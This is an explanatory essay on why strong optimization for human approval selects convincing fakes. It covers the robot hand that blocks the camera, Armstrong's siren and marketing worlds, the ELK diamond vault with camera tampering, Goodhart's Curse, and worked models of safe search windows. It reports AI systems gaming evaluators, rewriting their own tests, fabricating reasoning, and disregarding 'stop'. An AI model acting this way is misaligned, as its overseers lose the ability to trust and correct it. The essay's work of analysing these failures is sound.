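# Why strong optimization finds convincing fakes that human judgment cannot tell from good outcomes

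## How a human verdict groups good outcomes with convincing fakes

Many AI systems learn from human approval. A person rates a result as good or bad, or picks the better of two, and training makes the system more likely to produce results that people approve of. This method suits tasks that nobody knows how to specify in code. But a person sees only part of any result, so a bad result can look exactly like a good one. How much this matters depends on how often such results occur, and on whether optimizing hard for approval produces more of them than chance would.

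OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error towards a score, without writing the score themselves. A person watched two video clips of a robot and chose the one closer to the goal. Software fitted a score to many such choices, the robot practiced until it scored well, and the person compared new clips. One robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

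A *state* is a full description of an outcome, including what the judge does not see. In this example, it includes the three-dimensional position of every finger and of the object. An *approval label* is the judge's verdict on a state, either a yes or no or a score, and a *judgment class* is the set of all states that receive the same label. A *genuine outcome* is an approved state that has the quality the judge cares about, which here means that the hand is holding the object. A *convincing fake* is an approved state that lacks this quality but that the judge cannot tell from a genuine outcome.

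Calling an outcome a fake does not imply intent. The robot didn't need any notion of a camera or an evaluator; a certain hand position scored well, and training made it more common. Whether a fake is convincing depends on the judge and the view. Once the white lines were in the scene, the same hand position was recognizable as a fake.

### What a summary keeps and what it drops

A verdict is a very short summary of a very long description. It keeps some distinctions between states and drops the rest, which physicists call *coarse-graining*. A thermometer reading does this to a gas, since countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, treat any observation of limited precision as a many-to-one function of the full state. Such a function sorts every state into exactly one group, and these groups together form a *partition*. Two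 instruments can give the same partition, one can give a finer partition than the other, or each can separate some states that the other groups together.

Human raters also drop distinctions, sometimes because they are told to. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind OpenAI's post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters clips of one to two seconds and told them to decide only on events they saw in the clip. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but the researchers removed this penalty because torques are not directly visible on video. Two gaits that looked alike and differed only in joint torque then counted as equally good.

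In statistics, a summary $T = t(X)$ of the state $X$ is *sufficient* for a target $Y$ if, once $T$ is known, the rest of $X$ adds nothing to the prediction of $Y$. The full state is trivially sufficient, so Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, also define a *minimal* sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. It is the coarsest summary that still predicts the target as well as the full state does.

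There is a simple test for which states it merges. Two states $x$ and $x'$ fall into the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for the target:

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y \mid X = x').$$

This is because these probabilities are themselves a sufficient statistic, and every other sufficient statistic determines them. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) gives this argument in general form.

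To apply the test to the robot hand, suppose the judge answers "good" whenever the clip looks like a grasp, and the arm then rises, lifting the object if the hand really holds it. There are four possible states, depending on whether the clip looks like a grasp and whether the hand holds the object.

| State | Hand holds object? | Clip looks like a grasp? | Verdict | Object after the arm rises | Group, if the target is the verdict | Group, if the target is the verdict and the object's position |
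|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp in plain view | yes | yes | good | in the air | A | 1 |
| Real grasp, hidden from the camera | yes | no | bad | in the air | B | 2 |
| Empty hand in front of the object | no | yes | good | on the table | A | 3 |
| Empty hand off to the side | no | no | bad | on the table | B | 4 |

A summary that only has to predict the judge's verdict needs just two groups. A real grasp in plain view and an empty hand in front of the object are in the same group, because the difference between them doesn't help predict the judge's answer. If the summary must also predict the object's later position, it has to separate them, because one ends with the object in the air and the other with the object on the table. A summary that had to predict only the position would group the hidden grasp with the visible one, even though the judge separates them.

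Which details of a state are relevant therefore depends on what they are supposed to be relevant to. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second signal, such as the information a picture of a face provides about a name. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a summary of an agent's situation can merge fewer states when it has to predict more. According to *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a summary that must match both the rewards and the way one state leads to the next is finer than one that must match only the long-run value of each action.

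### Natural latents

Natural latents are an attempt to specify when the world, rather than anybody's choice of target, fixes the right groups. A latent is a variable that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent *natural* over a set of observables if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the observables are independent of one another given the latent, so the latent carries everything they share. The second, redundancy, is that each observable alone is enough to determine the latent, so the latent carries nothing beyond what they share.

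Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is temperature. Well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium all yield the same temperature, and given the temperature, their molecular details are independent. They prove that any other variable that makes the observables independent, once its value is given, must contain enough information to determine the natural latent. Two observers with quite different concepts would then both be able to determine the natural latent, provided that their models explain the same observations.

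The theorem applies to the robot only after someone has picked the observables. Suppose they are the clip and the object's later position, and that these have nothing in common except whether the hand holds the object. In ordinary attempts, each nearly settles that question, so "the hand holds the object" is approximately a natural latent between them. If the observables are instead two frames of one clip, they share how the scene looks from a single camera, which can be the same for a real grasp and a fake. Some choices give no natural latent. The Alignment Forum essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where three single flips have no natural latent because one flip cannot reveal the bias, but two batches of 500 flips do have one.

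Natural latents therefore change where the choice of target is made but do not remove that choice. A judge who sees only the clip can base a verdict only on the clip, and the theorem does not guarantee that the verdict will agree with the latent in every state.

### Why the label is reliable on ordinary states

None of this matters much while fakes are rare. They are rare in the *base distribution*, meaning how often each state arises when nothing is selecting for approval. For example, a grasping program written with no thought to the camera would place the hand between the lens and the object only by accident.

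Suppose the program makes 20,000 attempts. In 10,000 of them the hand grasps the object in plain view, and in the other 10,000 it misses. In one of the misses, the hand happens to stop where it blocks the view and looks like a grasp. The judge approves 10,001 attempts, including the one fake, so a person who trusts the judge's approval is wrong about one approved attempt in 10,000. A second camera would separate the fake from the real grasps, but for most purposes it would be a waste of money, because it is worth installing only if it costs less per approved attempt than one ten-thousandth of the harm an unnoticed miss would do.

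The judge's *false positive rate*, the share of bad outputs it accepts as good, is also one in ten thousand here. The rate is low because the pose is rare, even though the judge cannot recognize the blocked view and would approve it every time it came up. The rate therefore depends on both the judge and the base distribution.

Rarity also explains why a summary may merge the fake with real grasps even when its target includes the object's position. Exact sufficiency allows no loss, but Goldfeld and Polyanskiy survey a looser standard, the *information bottleneck*, under which a summary retains as little information as possible about the state while keeping at least a set amount about the target. In the example above, knowing whether an attempt succeeded gives one bit, since half of all attempts succeed. Telling the one fake from the 10,000 real grasps adds only about 0.0015 bits per approved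 attempt, so even a very small tolerance for loss lets the summary drop that distinction. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme case, in which the summary weights each state by how often the agent visits it. If the agent never reaches the part of the task where reward appears, it observes only zero rewards, and merging the entire task into a single state counts as a valid summary.

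In experiments, labels from quick looks can be good enough to train on. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as efficient as error-free ones and equally efficient. These results are rough because they come from single runs. The tasks were also ones where raters could see nearly everything of interest on the screen, such as whether the middle of a hopping robot moved to the right. Results on the Atari video games in the same paper were more mixed. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Poor labels like these are a different problem from a label that is right about nearly everything but wrong about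 one special pose.

### Selecting for approval

Training deliberately moves a system away from the base distribution. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects among states, usually measured in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates it as the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the outcome in question. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, takes two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. A one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power*, which gives that figure, also notes that the measure is not fully rigorous until one specifies what a random try is, which fixing a base distribution does.

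Picking the best of $n$ random samples applies about $\log_2 n$ bits of optimization, so the best of 1,024 applies about ten. A related measure, the *KL divergence*, measures how far selection moves a distribution from the base distribution, in units called nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Keeping only the best 1,024th of all states gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, which is also ten bits.

People are too slow to judge every state that such a process tries. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a *reward model*, a model that learns to predict human ratings and then serves as the target of training or selection. Theirs gives each moment of behavior a number $\hat r$. Writing $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the totals of those numbers over two clips, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip is

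$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

The software adjusts $\hat r$ until these predictions fit the raters' choices. In the robotics tasks, the reward model took the robot's observations and actions as input, so it could in principle detect facts that the raters missed. But it was trained to fit the raters' choices, so a pose that raters mistook for a grasp would get the score of a grasp, whatever other information the model had.

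Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, is the same method under the name it now has in work on language models: it trains a model towards outputs that raters prefer. In the standard form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

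where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it.

The reward model is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. It has judgment classes of its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a wholly fabricated argument that receive exactly the same score. They write that early in training, a high score goes along with real quality. *Goodhart's law* is the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward hacking* is the resulting failure, in which the measured reward goes up while the intended goal goes unmet or suffers. Convincing fakes nearly always exist somewhere among the possible states, so whether reward hacking happens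 in a given case depends on whether they are *reachable*, meaning that a search with a given budget is likely to find and choose them.

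## The argument from thought experiments, and the objections to it

The argument that a strong enough search will find convincing fakes began with thought experiments about superintelligent AI, before RLHF was used on language models. Several of the objections are just as old.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden this from its makers. They allow it only to design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with the steps that would bring each one about. If the inspectors approve a world, it is created exactly as designed. The AI does all of this honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

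The inspectors' values and their methods for examining a world are part of what Armstrong calls their *inspection criteria*. The methods include what they look at first, how they follow up a suspicion, which statistics they ask for and how they try to catch deception. However clever these methods are, they are far simpler than a whole universe, so many different universes pass inspection. The AI can pick one that passes but is as bad as possible wherever the inspectors don't look, which Armstrong calls a *siren world*. It might seem strange and unpleasant at first, with a hint of something worth a closer look. Each doubt the inspectors pursue then leads to new evidence that the AI understands human values, while the suffering is hidden at a level of complexity no human mind will reach.

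The next step in the argument is that siren worlds can arise without a deceptive AI. They are possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through all possible worlds will find some. Armstrong admits that such a search may not be so dangerous. A siren world has to contain both the horrors and the machinery that hides them, so genuinely good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, and a random choice among the top candidates would then probably be a good one.

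*Marketing worlds* are harder to dismiss. A marketing world is the one that does best on inspection, and everything in it serves that end, but nobody has hidden anything evil in it. Armstrong compares two superintelligences competing for an outside observer's score. One looks after a population of independently happy people and does not compel them to do anything. The other has puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. The second should score higher, because happy people don't spend their days proving their happiness to a hypothetical observer.

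If siren worlds only tie with good worlds on score, a search will pick one only when siren worlds are common or easy to find. A marketing world scores higher than good worlds, so a search that takes the maximum over all worlds will pick it however rare it is. Extra checks do not change this in principle, because if a world must pass a summary test, then an automated check and then a brief human look, the search selects for worlds that pass all three.

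Armstrong advises optimizing less. If the inspectors decide what counts as an acceptable world and then choose at random among the worlds that qualify, the result is probably good, because siren and marketing worlds meet very specific conditions and ordinary acceptable worlds outnumber them. Taking the best of a thousand random worlds would also be safe but useless, since Armstrong guesses that finding a good world takes at least a trillion tries. More tries raise both the quality of the best world and the risk that it is a fake. A commenter suggested stopping at the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. Another option is to consider only the futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AIs. That gives $2^{25}$ futures, or about 33.6 million, which is probably too few to include a marketing world, provided that none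 of those AIs is optimizing to pass inspection.

The safety of choosing a world at random depends on how many of the acceptable worlds are fakes. Another commenter noted that AIs with slightly botched values may be much more common than AIs with the right ones, and that the worlds they produce may look like siren or marketing worlds. In that case, most acceptable worlds could be fakes. A random choice also doesn't help in the original story, where the evil AI can fill the whole pool of candidates with siren worlds. Years later, a reader asked whether carefully modeling one's own uncertainty and preferences would work better than avoiding optimization. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought that some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

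### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a version closer to real machine learning. An AI protects a diamond from thieves by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Most action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and judge it. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people would like. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

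Unlike Armstrong's inspectors, the owners of the vault have a source that contains the missing fact, namely the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because somebody will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a component that uses this computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

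However, two very different reporters would answer the easy questions perfectly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's account of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two agree whenever the person would be right, and disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. Training on the easy cases therefore cannot distinguish them, and if the people who label those cases make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. Searching for plans that a human simulator approves of is again a search for plans that fool people.

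An obvious remedy is to install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. It may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they consider it dangerous for the owners to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later account of the same research program, the Alignment Research Center still aims to distinguish cases where the diamond stays from cases where it only appears to.

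The vault case is evidence only that training could produce a human simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a worst-case standard, under which a training method fails if someone can describe any coherent situation where it goes wrong, however unlikely. The paper does not estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### Goodhart's Curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, gets a similar result from ordinary statistical error. Suppose that five actions are each worth \$10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of \$2. Five other actions each lose \$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. The estimates are unbiased, but someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate averages about \$12 among the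 good actions and about \$96 among the bad ones. This is the *optimizer's curse*. Goodhart's Curse is the same effect when a powerful AI maximizes an imperfect measure of human values. Even without any ill will, the AI tends to choose outcomes whose value the measure overstates, and a wider search tends to find bigger overstatements.

Statisticians correct for the optimizer's curse by distrusting high estimates from noisy sources. This requires knowing how noisy each source is, and Arbital argues that a wide search will also exploit mistakes in that knowledge. In its example, people give an AI a flawed definition of its goal in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what the goal implies and heeds human warnings. After scanning a brain in detail, it becomes certain that the goal means giving everyone heroin, and it no longer treats shouts of "stop" as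 informative.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues restated the argument in April 2026 for language models and other large models. Their *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* attributes reward hacking to three forces. The first is compression, the loss of detail that puts a valid proof and a fabricated argument in the same judgment class. The second is optimization, which pushes the model into the bad parts of that class because reaching a high reward there takes less computation. The third is co-adaptation, in which the model and the evaluator adjust to each other and the evaluator's blind spots often persist.

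An optimizer selects Armstrong's marketing worlds because they score higher than good worlds. The fabricated argument only scores as well as the proof, and on this hypothesis training favors it because it is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues apply this to several kinds of reward hacking. Longer and more deferential answers are easier to produce than better reasoning. If a checker is given only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented steps earns the same reward as a real derivation. An AI agent with access to its own tests can rewrite them. None of this requires a search through all possible outputs, since training only has to come across the easier version first or more often.

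This is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues propose it in a survey to unify failures that other researchers had already found, so fitting those failures is a weak test of it. The hypothesis depends mostly on the claim that high reward is easier to get in the bad parts of a class, which is not necessarily true for every task.

The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes how training on human ratings could produce convincing fakes. A model sometimes misrepresents its work by accident. Raters penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reward those they miss, so the ones that survive get harder to catch. But one participant points out that raters also reward work that looks good because it is good. Training reinforces both good work and misrepresentations that raters miss, and the balance depends largely on which is the easier way to please the rater.

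### The cost of concealment

For many goals, the easiest way to produce an outcome that looks good may be to produce one that is good. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a critic imagined asking an AI to design a fast, efficient and durable car without mentioning aerodynamics. The AI would not design a brick-shaped car, because a brick is slow, and a fast brick, if possible at all, would take more work than a normal car. The critic thought the same was true of societies. Freedom, education and a fair distribution of wealth tend to come with low crime, so a world with all three and rampant crime would take extra effort to build. The critic accepted that a malevolent AI could construct siren worlds on purpose, but did not believe that marketing worlds would arise without such an AI.

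Armstrong replied that even if some worlds have a lot of both a specified good and an unspecified one, the world with the most of the specified good may not be among them. When resources are limited, a world with the most bananas possible will probably have no apples. The inspectors also choose by appearance, so if real liberty makes a world look even slightly less free or happy than staged liberty would, a search for the best-looking world will pick the staged version.

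Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of measurement. A car's speed on a test track depends on its shape, so optimizing for measured speed improves the shape. If the judge sees only a photograph of the speedometer, an object that cannot move can pass with a rigged dial, and rigging a dial is much easier than designing a car. The critic's argument therefore holds where the judge measures something that physically depends on the quality in question, but it is much weaker where the judge sees only an image or a report that the search can alter directly.

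Whether faking a result is easier than achieving it also depends on the difficulty of the task. Faking a simple task may take more effort than doing it, but a fake cure for cancer could be far easier to produce than a real one, unless the judge has a good test for cures. Another commenter suggested that improving a world gets harder as it approaches perfection, while exploiting a human bias stays about equally hard. If so, optimization would bring real improvement at first and mostly deception later in the same search.

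### Whether stricter selection makes outcomes worse

In a longer dispute under the post, commenters argued about whether a narrower search finds a higher proportion of bad worlds. They disagreed partly because they meant different things by "narrower". Armstrong meant a search that looks at fewer worlds, whereas a critic meant one that accepts only worlds with very high scores.

Armstrong argued that the number of worlds searched affects whether a fake is chosen. Suppose that one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. A sample of $10^{102}$ worlds should contain about a hundred acceptable worlds and will almost certainly contain no fakes. A sample of $10^{121}$ should contain about ten fakes, even though the underlying proportion of fakes is the same. If fakes rank above everything else, one of them will come first.

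The critic accepted this but asked why the highest-scoring worlds should be worse than other acceptable worlds. If score and real value are unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top scorer is on average as good as a random choice, and if they are even slightly positively related, it is better. Arbital gives a similar example from Scott Garrabrant. When a visible and a hidden quantity are jointly normal and positively correlated, the best way to get a high value of the hidden one is to pick the highest value of the visible one. With a correlation of 0.5, a state four standard deviations above average on the visible quantity is, on average, two above average on the hidden one.

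An imperfect score is therefore not enough to make the argument work. If the score $U$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true value $V$, even unlimited search does little harm. Let $\hat{x}$ be the state with the highest score and $x^*$ the state that is really best. Then

$$V(\hat{x}) \ge U(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge V(x^*) - 2\varepsilon,$$

so the chosen state is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. One of the participants in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* makes this point in words: an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, and the danger comes from regions where it is wildly wrong.

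The replies to the critic gave reasons to expect such regions near the top. Once every remaining candidate seems very good, a small further gain in appearance may be easier to get from the judge's mistakes than from real quality. Armstrong's puppets are an extreme case. These reasons are plausible but do not prove that the relation between score and value turns negative, and according to Arbital, nobody had yet set out convincing conditions for Goodhart's Curse. *Extremal Goodhart* is the name for cases where selection reaches states unlike those in which the proxy tracked the goal, and the proxy fails there.

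### The analogy with learned faces

Another objection is that machine learning is good at capturing complicated human concepts. Grace (2022) compares human values to faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists weak points in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. Image generators produce faces that people find entirely convincing, even though nobody can write down a full description of a human face and one might expect a learned model to leave out something essential. Perhaps AI systems can learn human values just as well.

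Critics replied that a generator produces typical faces, while an AI that pursues a goal looks for the highest score. The image that scores highest on a face detector may look nothing like a person. A defender of the analogy answered that nobody generates faces by maximizing a detector's score, and that the most probable point in a generator's internal space produces a normal face. But someone who wants an excellent essay rather than a typical one needs a way to recognize excellence that still works on unusual essays.

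A system can be trained to seek a high score while staying close to typical examples, as in RLHF with a KL penalty. This makes fakes harder to reach, but also unusually good outcomes. That matters little for faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one, but a cure for a disease that nobody has cured is not typical of anything in the training data. The analogy is therefore reassuring mainly about tasks where good results are already common.

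An AI could also learn a concept without pursuing it. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant suggests giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, which might specify every important aspect of happiness. The other expects that an AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labeled examples. The worry is that strong training on human ratings would direct the AI towards the rating process instead of happiness.

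### Agents that do not maximize an evaluation

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that designers create much of this problem themselves by building an agent whose only aim is a high evaluation. Turner imagines a mother who could make her badly behaved child care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the child would behave the same either way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she mistakenly gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near him. A child who cares about ratings discovers this and starts to hang around the gym, while a child who cares about work has no reason to look for such errors.

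On this view, not all planning is a search for the plan with the highest evaluation. A person typically considers two or three plans and uses judgment to choose between them, without searching for the plan they would rate highest. Turner grants that an agent that plans this way could still fall for a bad plan, but it would not be searching for one, as an agent that maximizes an evaluator's output would be. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against agents as intelligent as the one it has to judge.

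One reply is that such agents may be too useful to avoid. Christiano and colleagues consider not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences, but worry that if this method works very well, somebody will use it anyway. Another reply is that human planning is not very safe either. People consider few plans, yet they still create or follow cults and destructive ideologies, and an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does.

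A third reply is that training must first produce the well-motivated child, and a judge who is fooled during training can teach it the wrong motives. Suppose an AI in training puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and the trainers don't notice and reward it. They are then teaching it to care about pictures of diamonds. Turner's argument is about how a finished agent makes decisions, and explicitly not about the use of ratings during training. But training on ratings also selects for approval, so the judge still has to be reliable at that stage. This is an easier requirement, since the judge faces only what an agent in training produces and not every plan that a smarter successor could devise.

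### Relative cost and the method of search

Much of the disagreement is about how hard fakes are to produce compared with genuine outcomes, and how the search chooses among the states it finds. Under a yes-or-no label, genuine outcomes and fakes tie. If the search takes the first approved state it finds, the chance of getting a fake is the share of fakes among the approved states it generates, which is larger when fakes are easier to produce. If the label is a score and the search keeps the highest-scoring state, even a very rare fake can be chosen, provided the search finds it and it scores higher than every genuine outcome found. Stopping at the first acceptable state avoids this danger, but it doesn't help when fakes are easier to produce than genuine outcomes.

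## A worked model of when a search selects fakes

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how rarity, effort and the method of search combine. Suppose a search draws $n$ independent random movements for a robot arm. One movement in 100 is a genuine grasp, so $g = 0.01$. One in 1,000,000 is a convincing fake that leaves an empty hand between the camera and the object, so $f = 0.000001$. The judge approves both kinds and rejects everything else. The search then picks one of the approved movements.

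### Picking at random among approved states

If the judge says only yes or no, the search has no reason to prefer one approved movement to another, so suppose that it picks one at random. The chance that the pick is a fake is then the share of fakes among approved movements in the base distribution:

$$\frac{f}{f+g} = \frac{1}{10{,}001}.$$

Searching harder for a bare label does not by itself favor fakes, because the number of draws does not appear in this formula. A million draws contain one fake on average, but also about 10,000 genuine grasps. More draws only raise the chance that the search finds anything to pick, from 63% at 100 draws to more than 99.99% at 1,000.

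The usual count of $\log_2 n$ bits overstates the optimization pressure here, because the best of a million draws is no more strongly selected than the best of a thousand. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, two equally likely outputs have rewards of 0 and 1, and the divergence never exceeds one bit, however large $n$ is. For the robot arm, the divergence is at most $\log_2(1/(f+g))$, or 6.6 bits, which is the amount needed to get an approved movement at all.

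Reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward also treats all accepted outputs alike. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every distribution over accepted outputs earns the same reward, so a model that always grasps the object earns as much as one that always blocks the camera. Adding a KL penalty makes the optimum unique. As the penalty gets weaker, this optimum approaches the base distribution with the rejected outputs removed and the accepted ones in their original proportions, so the share of fakes would again be one in 10,001.

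More sampling does not lower the share of fakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs also pass, which limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used.

They also found that the share of false positives rises with the number of attempts when some tasks are harder than others. The model reproduces this if half of the tasks are like the grasping task and the other half are so hard that genuine outcomes are as rare as fakes, at one in a million each. With 100 draws per task, nearly all approved outcomes come from the easy tasks, and about three in 10,000 are fakes. With a million draws per task, the search also finds an approved outcome on 86% of the hard tasks. Half of those outcomes are fakes, which brings the overall fake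 share to 23%. The overall share rises, even though the share on each task stays the same, because more of the approved outcomes now come from hard tasks, where approval was never good evidence.

### Taking the cheapest approved state

Most searches economize on something, such as computing time, the length of a program or the number of steps. Suppose that the search takes whichever approved movement uses the least energy, and that every fake uses less energy than every genuine grasp, because a hand can block the camera without closing around anything. One fake in the sample is then enough for the search to pick a fake. The chance that none of the $n$ draws is a fake is $(1-f)^n$, so the chance of picking one is

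$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Draws | Chance of picking a genuine grasp | Chance of picking a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At 100 draws, the search finds nothing to approve in the remaining 37% of cases. The best number of draws is about 917. With fewer, the search is too likely to find nothing, and with more, the added risk of a fake outweighs the small increase in the chance of finding a grasp.

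Between these two failures there is a *safe window*. It opens at about $1/g$ draws, where a genuine outcome becomes likely, and closes at about $1/f$, where a fake becomes likely. Here it runs from 100 to 1,000,000 draws. Its width in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{1/f}{1/g} = \log_2\frac{g}{f} = 13.3.$$

The chance of a fake is already 63% at the far end of this range, so "safe" is a loose word for it. To have at least a 99% chance of finding a genuine grasp and at most a 1% chance of picking a fake, a search has to stay between about 460 and 10,050 draws, a range only 4.5 bits wide.

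The window's width depends on how much rarer fakes are than genuine outcomes, not on how rare either is. In the thought experiment with one acceptable world in $10^{100}$ and one siren or marketing world in $10^{120}$, the window is 66 bits wide. A search over all possible worlds still goes past the end of it. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of states, and limits on KL divergence can both stop the search before that point.

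It is an extreme assumption that every fake is cheaper than every genuine outcome. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze a case in which the two ranges overlap, with scores instead of costs. A reward model scores $n$ answers and the search keeps the top one. The scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers follow one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect answer eventually catches up, at about

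$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose correct answers score two points higher on average. If the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, the incorrect ones catch up at around 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 2, they catch up at around seven samples. The formula is a rough guide, and it leaves out how common correct answers are. If correct answers have the larger spread, then on this model incorrect ones fall further behind as the sample grows, and the chance of picking a correct answer approaches 100%.

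### A gradual preference for cheap states

A search may also prefer cheap states without insisting on the cheapest. One way to model this is to multiply the base probability of each approved state by $e^{-b \times \text{cost}}$, where $b$ is the strength of the preference. At $b = 0$ cost makes no difference, and as $b$ grows the cheapest states take over. If all genuine grasps cost $c_g$ and all fakes cost $c_f$, then

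$$P(\text{fake}) = \frac{f e^{-b c_f}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{genuine}) = \frac{g e^{-b c_g}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the two numerators, so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the first by the second cancels $Z$ and gives the odds of a fake:

$$\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{genuine})} = \frac{f}{g}\, e^{b(c_g - c_f)}.$$

Suppose a genuine grasp takes 10 units of energy and a fake takes 2. At $b = 1$ the exponential is $e^8$, or about 2,981, which raises the odds of a fake from 0.0001 to about 0.3. The table compares this with the opposite case, in which the genuine grasp takes 2 units and the fake takes 10.

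| Strength of preference, $b$ | Fake share if fakes are cheaper | Fake share if fakes cost more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1 in 546,000 |
| 1 | 23% | 1 in 30 million |
| 1.15 | 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 | 99.9% | 1 in 89 billion |

The same pressure that fills the approved set with fakes in one case drives them out in the other. Taking logarithms shows why:

$$\ln(\text{odds of a fake}) = \ln\frac{f}{g} + b\,(c_g - c_f).$$

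The rarity of fakes determines where this line starts, and the effort they take relative to good outcomes determines its slope. If fakes take less effort, their rarity only delays the point at which they take over. If they take more, stronger pressure makes the outcome safer, and the safe window has no upper limit. The dispute about how much effort concealment takes is therefore about whether this line slopes up or down.

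### Scores work like costs

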